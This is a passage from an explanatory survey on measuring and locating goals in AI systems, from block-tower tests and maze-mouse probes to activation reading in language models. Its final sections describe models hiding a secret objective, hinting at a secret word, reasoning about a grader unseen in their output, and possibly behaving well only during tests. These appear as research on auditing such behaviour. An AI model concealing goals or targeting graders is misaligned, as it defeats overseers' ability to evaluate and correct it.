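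Everitt and colleagues gave language models four tasks with three to five simulated blocks. In the first, a model built the tallest two-block tower it could after taking any number of imprecise height measurements. In the second, it was given the heights and had to work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the third, it also had to build these towers, while random actions replaced one in five of its own and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted the work. The fourth combined all these demands. To predict what each model could achieve, the researchers tested its component skills separately and simulated an agent that used them fully.

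The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, and the order of the models was roughly the same in all four tasks. The shortfall was clearest in measuring, where every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. The length of the conversation does not fully explain this. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when they managed the whole task themselves.

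High skill did not guarantee a high score. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a requested pair of towers, but no better than the other models when it also had to plan them, so it scored lower. Instructions to the model had a moderate effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what its measuring skill allowed.

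In a forum discussion of the study, *GDM paper*, one reader considered the test mostly saturated, with Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scoring above 95 per cent and GPT-4 above 70. AI models have improved greatly since early 2025, so the ranking is out of date, and with scores already so close to the maximum, the test could not show whether newer models are more goal-directed. The reader also pointed out that the method works only for tasks whose results one can predict from separate skills.

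The score also measures goal-directedness only towards the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to give short answers or finish quickly. If the model takes few measurements for that reason, it gets a lower score even though it is pursuing another goal.

### The falling tower

Everitt and colleagues added a test that resembles Flint's example of an intruder who knocks down a wall to see whether the builders put it back. A model had to stack 15 blocks in a single tower, which collapsed at a preset height. The model could then give up or start again. In one run, an older version of GPT-4 lost its tower at five blocks, replied that the wind might make building infeasible, and stopped. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost its tower at 11 blocks, started again and stacked all 15. Ranking the models by the average height they reached gave much the same order as the main score, except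 among the Gemini models.

This agreement suggests that the score and persistence after a setback are related. But the two runs don't compare the models fairly, because the towers fell at different heights. After the collapse, each model was also told that strong winds were the cause and that it could stop, so a model might stop because it expects the next tower to fall too. Repeating the collapse with a message that the wind had died down would separate this belief from a lack of persistence. Rebuilding is also ambiguous, because a model stuck in a loop of building would look persistent. Everitt and colleagues found that weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement.

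The main score, by contrast, depends little on robustness. In the third task one action in five went wrong, but the same was true in the separate test of skill at building. A model that handled these mishaps badly in both would not score lower for it, because its fragility would count in the formula as a limit on its capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on the third task, although neither did it perfectly.

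### Three mice in a corridor

Three mice in a corridor illustrate the difference between predictability and robustness. Each starts ten squares to the left of the cheese, and arriving sooner is better. At each step a mouse moves left or right, and it stops if it reaches the cheese. The first mouse watches the cheese and heads for it. The second replays ten moves to the right without looking. The third watches the cheese but moves towards it only 60 per cent of the time. The table gives each mouse's maximum entropy score per move in an undisturbed run, and the effect of pushing it back three squares halfway through another run.

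| Mouse | Score per move (maximum 0.69) | Final distance from the cheese after the push |
|---|---|---|
| Heads for the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Replays ten moves | 0.69 | 3 squares |
| Moves towards the cheese 60 per cent of the time | At most 0.02 | 0, given enough time |

The third mouse's score is low because no model can predict its moves better than its own probabilities do, and 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 is only 0.02 above ln 0.5. Yet it reaches the cheese after about 50 steps on average, and the push adds only about 15 more. It is therefore an optimizing system by Flint's definition, while the second mouse is not. With a deadline of 20 steps, the third mouse would usually fail and would be a poor optimizer under both approaches. The first two mice get the same score because they behave the same way when nothing disturbs them, as the thermostat and the timer do in an undisturbed room.

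MacDermott and colleagues recognize that their score describes behaviour only in the situations used to compute it. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different places. They suggest that computing the score under interventions might separate true goals from ones that merely happen to fit the behaviour.

Suppose a mouse always turns right. If the cheese is always on the right, the mouse gets the maximum score of 0.69 for seeking cheese. If the cheese is on each side equally often, the mouse scores zero. If the cheese is always on the left, the mouse scores 0.69 again, but for avoiding cheese. An investigator would therefore have to record whether the mouse is seeking or avoiding the cheese, and compute a separate score for each position of the cheese. A mouse that scores high for seeking in every position has also passed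 the cheese-moving test in the perturbation protocol.

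## Looking for goals inside trained networks

Even if a mouse seeks the cheese wherever the experimenter puts it, it has been tested in only a limited number of mazes. Suppose the network controlling the mouse sends it to the cheese unless the maze has an unusual feature, found in one maze in 10,000, and then sends it to the corner. An experimenter who tries 1,000 random mazes has about a 90 per cent chance of missing that feature, and would need about 30,000 mazes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Until the feature appears, the hypotheses "reach the cheese" and "reach the cheese unless the feature appears" predict the same behaviour.

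In principle, an observer can identify an agent's goal by experiment alone. Arghal and colleagues point out that this requires the agent to see everything, optimize perfectly and generalize perfectly to new environments, and the observer to be free to design those environments. They also warn that a system with unwanted goals might behave well during a test because doing so serves those goals. More tests of the same kind would not expose such a system, but examining its internal workings might.

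### Reading and editing activations

A network's weights stay fixed after training, but each input produces a new set of intermediate numbers, called activations, in the network's layers. Researchers read a quantity from the activations with a probe, a small classifier trained separately. They run the network many times, record the activations and the true value of the quantity each time, and train the probe to predict the value from the activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible value and picks the value with the highest sum.

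If the probe succeeds on new cases, the activations contain information about the quantity, but the network may not use it. Similarly, a thermometer on a shelf shows a room's temperature even if the thermostat isn't connected to it. A powerful probe may also compute the quantity itself. In a maze task in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a multilayer probe recovered the distance to a goal almost perfectly from a learned representation, but it did equally well from the goal's coordinates and from a random transformation of them. In a fixed maze, a location determines its distance from every other location, so the probe could compute distances from any representation that distinguished the locations.

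To find out whether a network uses the information in its activations, researchers edit the activations while it runs and watch what it does. They can patch some activations, replacing them with values from another run, or add a fixed list of numbers called a steering vector. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on robot policies, grades claims that a network "represents" something by the evidence for them, from extracting a correlated signal to steering the network by editing that signal.

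Even a successful edit can be ambiguous, because the edited part may measure the current state, like a thermostat's thermometer, rather than set the goal, like its dial.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a goal inside one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network has 3.5 million weights, and during training the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze.

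Mini and colleagues first examined the network's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner divide at a fork. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A statistical model predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 per cent, using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The last seemed to matter even when the number of steps was the same, but it would not affect an agent whose only goal was to reach the cheese quickly. Neither "the cheese" nor "the corner" therefore describes the network's goal in every maze, and they conclude that it pursues several goals depending on context.

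About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds to positions in the maze. The researchers looked at pictures of the channels and found 11 with high values where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in these channels with values from a different maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

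The effect looks more modest when compared with that of randomly chosen channels. Replacing the 11 cheese channels changed move probabilities by an average of 1.26 percentage points across every open square of 30 mazes when the cheese location was random, and by 0.88 points when it was the same. For 11 random channels, the changes were 0.54 and 0.60 points. Most squares in a maze have only one sensible way forward, so the average can be small even if the changes at forks are large. But the 0.88-point change with the cheese in the same location suggests that the channels also respond to something besides the cheese.

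The researchers next tried to redirect the network by raising a single activation, at the position in one channel that corresponded to a chosen square. The network often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To score the edit, they removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct route of t steps:

score = (p_1 · p_2 · … · p_t)^(1/t).

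In 13-by-13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all 11 channels raised it to 0.695. The score is a probability per step, not the success rate for a whole route. If every step of a 20-step route has a probability of 0.647, the mouse completes the route without a mistake only about once in 6,000 attempts, though it may often arrive after correcting its mistakes. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

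In Flint's terms, this measures retargetability, meaning whether a small change gives a system a new target while leaving it robust. The change here is to just one of 32,768 activations, but it can redirect the mouse to only some targets. Because the score is calculated along the direct route from the start, it also does not measure whether a mouse pushed off that route would return to it.

Another of their experiments suggests that the edits changed what the network detected in the maze rather than its goal. The researchers subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the mouse less likely to head for the cheese, and in some mazes had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector did not make the mouse more likely to head for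 the cheese. This is easier to explain if the vector represents the presence of cheese, which the network has already detected, than if it represents a desire for cheese. The vector also worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. The cheese channels therefore seem more like the thermostat's thermometer than its dial. To find something like the dial, researchers would need an edit that made the mouse pursue a different kind of thing while the network still detected the cheese correctly.

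### A plan for pushing boxes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans rather than goals in an agent trained to play Sokoban. In this puzzle, the agent must push four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. It cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned from reward alone, without a built-in model of the game. Its network has three layers, each with 32 memory values for every square of the board, and updates these values three times before each move.

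The researchers trained linear probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Each probe received only the 32 activations for one square and had 160 adjustable numbers, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. The probes predicted the agent's future far better than similar probes given the board instead of the activations.

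Together, the predictions for all the squares formed a map of arrows leading from boxes to targets. The arrows spread forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changed when a route turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the extra computation made the decoded plan more accurate.

The researchers then edited the plan. In each of 200 specially designed levels, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a longer one, and it normally took the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short path, and a vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. In another 200 levels they did the same with the route of a box. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the longer route.

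| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar size sometimes worked too, and their success varied greatly between sets. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. Still, the probe vectors outperformed the random ones by enough to show that the agent acts on the plan the probes decode.

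The agent still brought every box to a target after these edits changed its plan, which is a form of what Nagel called plasticity. A decoded plan lets us predict what the agent will do next and what it would do if the plan changed. It does not show which goal the plan serves, because two agents with different goals could intend to push the same boxes along the same routes.

### A language model's map and its moves

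Arghal and colleagues combined both kinds of evidence in their study of GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that sometimes took a detour for a useless key. In the main test, they ran the model ten times on each of 300 grids, which covered five sizes and six wall densities. They also trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations just before it began to reason.

A non-linear probe correctly identified the contents of about 70 per cent of squares. In 11-by-11 grids, it identified 75.7 per cent, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The decoded maps usually marked several squares around the true position of the agent or the goal, but the most likely square was on average less than two steps from the correct one.

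The researchers then tested whether the model's mistakes made sense on its own map of the grid. They checked whether each move was among the best on the true grid and whether it was among the best on the decoded map.

| Grids | Moves that were best on the true grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Share of mistaken moves that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
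| 11 by 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Densest walls, all sizes | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Across all sizes, 57.9 per cent of the mistaken moves were the best moves on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Separating these two causes would improve on behavioural tests, which count both as failures.

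However, the figure needs to be compared with a baseline, because only two moves are possible in a corridor. If the decoded map points the wrong way there, any mistaken move that avoids the walls will agree with it. The model's moves also matched the true grid better than they matched the decoded map that supposedly guided them. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 86.6 per cent in the smallest grids and 61.1 per cent in the largest were right on the true grid. In those cases the probe probably reconstructed the grid incorrectly, since the model evidently had the information to choose correctly.

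Another probe was used to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. Its accuracy on the next move rose from 41.5 per cent before the model reasoned to 66.5 per cent afterwards. It predicted the first five moves correctly in at most 7.3 per cent of cases, which is low for a plan but far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing.

Editing the model's activations was much less successful than reading them. The researchers took pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was best in both, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying them at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying them at all layers always did, but that replaces so much that it hardly narrows down where the information is.

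In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed up by testing the same model in a 9-by-9 grid with a key and a locked door. They could predict fairly well how settled the model's next move was from activations near the end of its reasoning. But a steering vector meant to produce a particular move did so in 3.6 per cent of cases, as often as a random vector of the same size. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8 per cent of cases.

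Changing the model's written reasoning worked far better. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, it switched to that move whenever it had been less than 70 per cent sure, and in 62.5 per cent of cases where it had been at least 95 per cent sure. Much of what determines such an agent's next move is in text that anyone can read. The text may still omit something important, and in three examples the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

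Okcu and colleagues also tried to infer how much the model valued each state, which is closer to a goal than a map is. Their estimates predicted only 45.2 per cent of its moves in new states, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four moves. The model's preferences are therefore among the least certain of the things researchers have tried to recover from it.

### Two tasks and a thousand networks

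In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a trained network contains a goal to find. They appeal to multiple realizability, the idea that different physical or computational arrangements can produce the same mental state or function. Two networks might both pursue cheese without having anything recognizable in common, and a single network might pursue it in several ways.

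To illustrate the problem, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the points came from different distributions. They then used another classifier to predict which task each network had learned from its raw weights. Linear and non-linear classifiers both did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded, though they acknowledge that the classifier's biases might explain the failure.

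There is a more ordinary explanation if the networks had more than one layer. Take a network with two weights, a and b, that multiplies its input by a and then by b. The weights (2, 3), (3, 2) and (−2, −3) all multiply the input by 6, while (2, −3) and (−2, 3) multiply it by −6. No linear classifier given a and b can separate the two groups, but the product ab does. Larger networks have many more equivalent arrangements. Ten hidden units can appear in any of 3,628,800 orders without changing what a network computes, so weights in the same position in two networks may have different roles. Running each network on a few well-chosen points should also reveal its task, provided the tasks require different answers.

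The experiment therefore has little bearing on probes, which read activations within one network. Researchers train a probe on the network it will read, and each channel in that network keeps its position from one input to the next. The experiment also used tasks that do not involve steering toward a target. A network that sorts points is not an optimizing system in Flint's sense, and the function that the classifier failed to recover was not a goal. Its results do not show that larger networks would be harder to read, since size adds both equivalent arrangements and structure that researchers can look for.

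Multiple realizability is still a practical problem for anyone who studies activations. A probe for one network may be useless in another, and redundancy within a network can make an edit fail. In the maze network, for example, other channels besides the 11 also tracked the cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard give two further arguments that do not depend on the experiment. First, a mouse may register only that it is looking for something yellow, so whether it is directed towards cheese depends partly on what is yellow in its surroundings. No probe could then find "cheese" in the mouse, though an experimenter could put down something else yellow and see what the mouse did. Second, they cite research on real mice whose brain cells track progress through a task without representing a particular goal. A system might likewise steer reliably towards a target through a sequence of local steps, without any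 internal component that sets the target. Failing to find a represented goal is therefore weak evidence that a system has no target.

### Goals and instructions in language models

By late 2026, researchers could read some of a language model's intentions in ordinary words. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a coding model lists of two to four steps, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They studied its attention heads, the parts of the network that bring information from earlier text to the current position, and found 122 whose combined output represented the next step. They took this output from three tokens before the code for that step began, inserted it into a separate run, and asked the model what operation it was performing. The model gave a correct or partly correct description of the coming step in at least 90 per cent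 of cases.

When the researchers made a broader set of 250 heads read the task list from a different prompt, the model wrote code for that prompt's next step about 94 per cent of the time, even in another programming language. The heads seem to reread the list repeatedly instead of storing a goal and carrying it forward. Replacing the signal for which steps were complete made the model skip to the predicted step in 57 per cent of cases, against 3 per cent for random heads. There was redundancy here too, since the model could still largely do the next step when the original 122 heads were cut off from the text, but not when all 250 were.

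This is better evidence of an internal goal than the maze study, because the same signal produces different code in different settings. But the goals were steps spelled out in the prompt. Outside coding, the method identified the rule behind a set of examples in 36 per cent of cases on average, and in fewer than 20 per cent when the rule was to translate into Spanish or German. Sen Sharma and colleagues also note that models of this size do not reliably persist past unexpected obstacles. The edits therefore show retargetability only in a weaker sense than Flint's.

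Auditors more often want to find a goal that nobody has told them about. *PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) trained a reader to turn a model's activations into a list of the instructions the model had received. When the prompt gave the model a secret objective and told the model to conceal it, the reader recovered 84 per cent of the hidden instructions. GPT-5.5, which was given only the model's reply, recovered 56 per cent. This comparison does not show how much the activations helped, because only the reader was specially trained for the task.

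Recovering an instruction also does not show that the model is following it. The model complied with none of 1,500 harmful requests, yet PRISM recovered 61.5 per cent of the harmful instructions. An auditor who treated the recovered instructions as the model's goals would have wrongly attributed harmful goals to it. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their labels mark the instructions in the prompt, not which instructions shaped the response.

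Natural language autoencoders do not need such labels. One model describes an activation in words, a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and both learn from the reconstruction error. Developers use them to audit models before release. According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers used them during the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. A behavioural test could miss such reasoning, because a model trying to satisfy a grader and one trying to help the user may give the same answer.

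The descriptions can be wrong, or can paraphrase nearby text without drawing on the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests them against a known answer, using 12 models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in the descriptions at 14 to 27 per cent of text positions. An auditor who read enough descriptions would probably notice it, but one who sampled only a few positions could easily miss it. A goal is also harder to verify than a secret word. To check a description that suggests a model is trying to please a grader, the auditor still has to change the grader's apparent preferences, keep the user's request the same, and see which one the model's answer follows.
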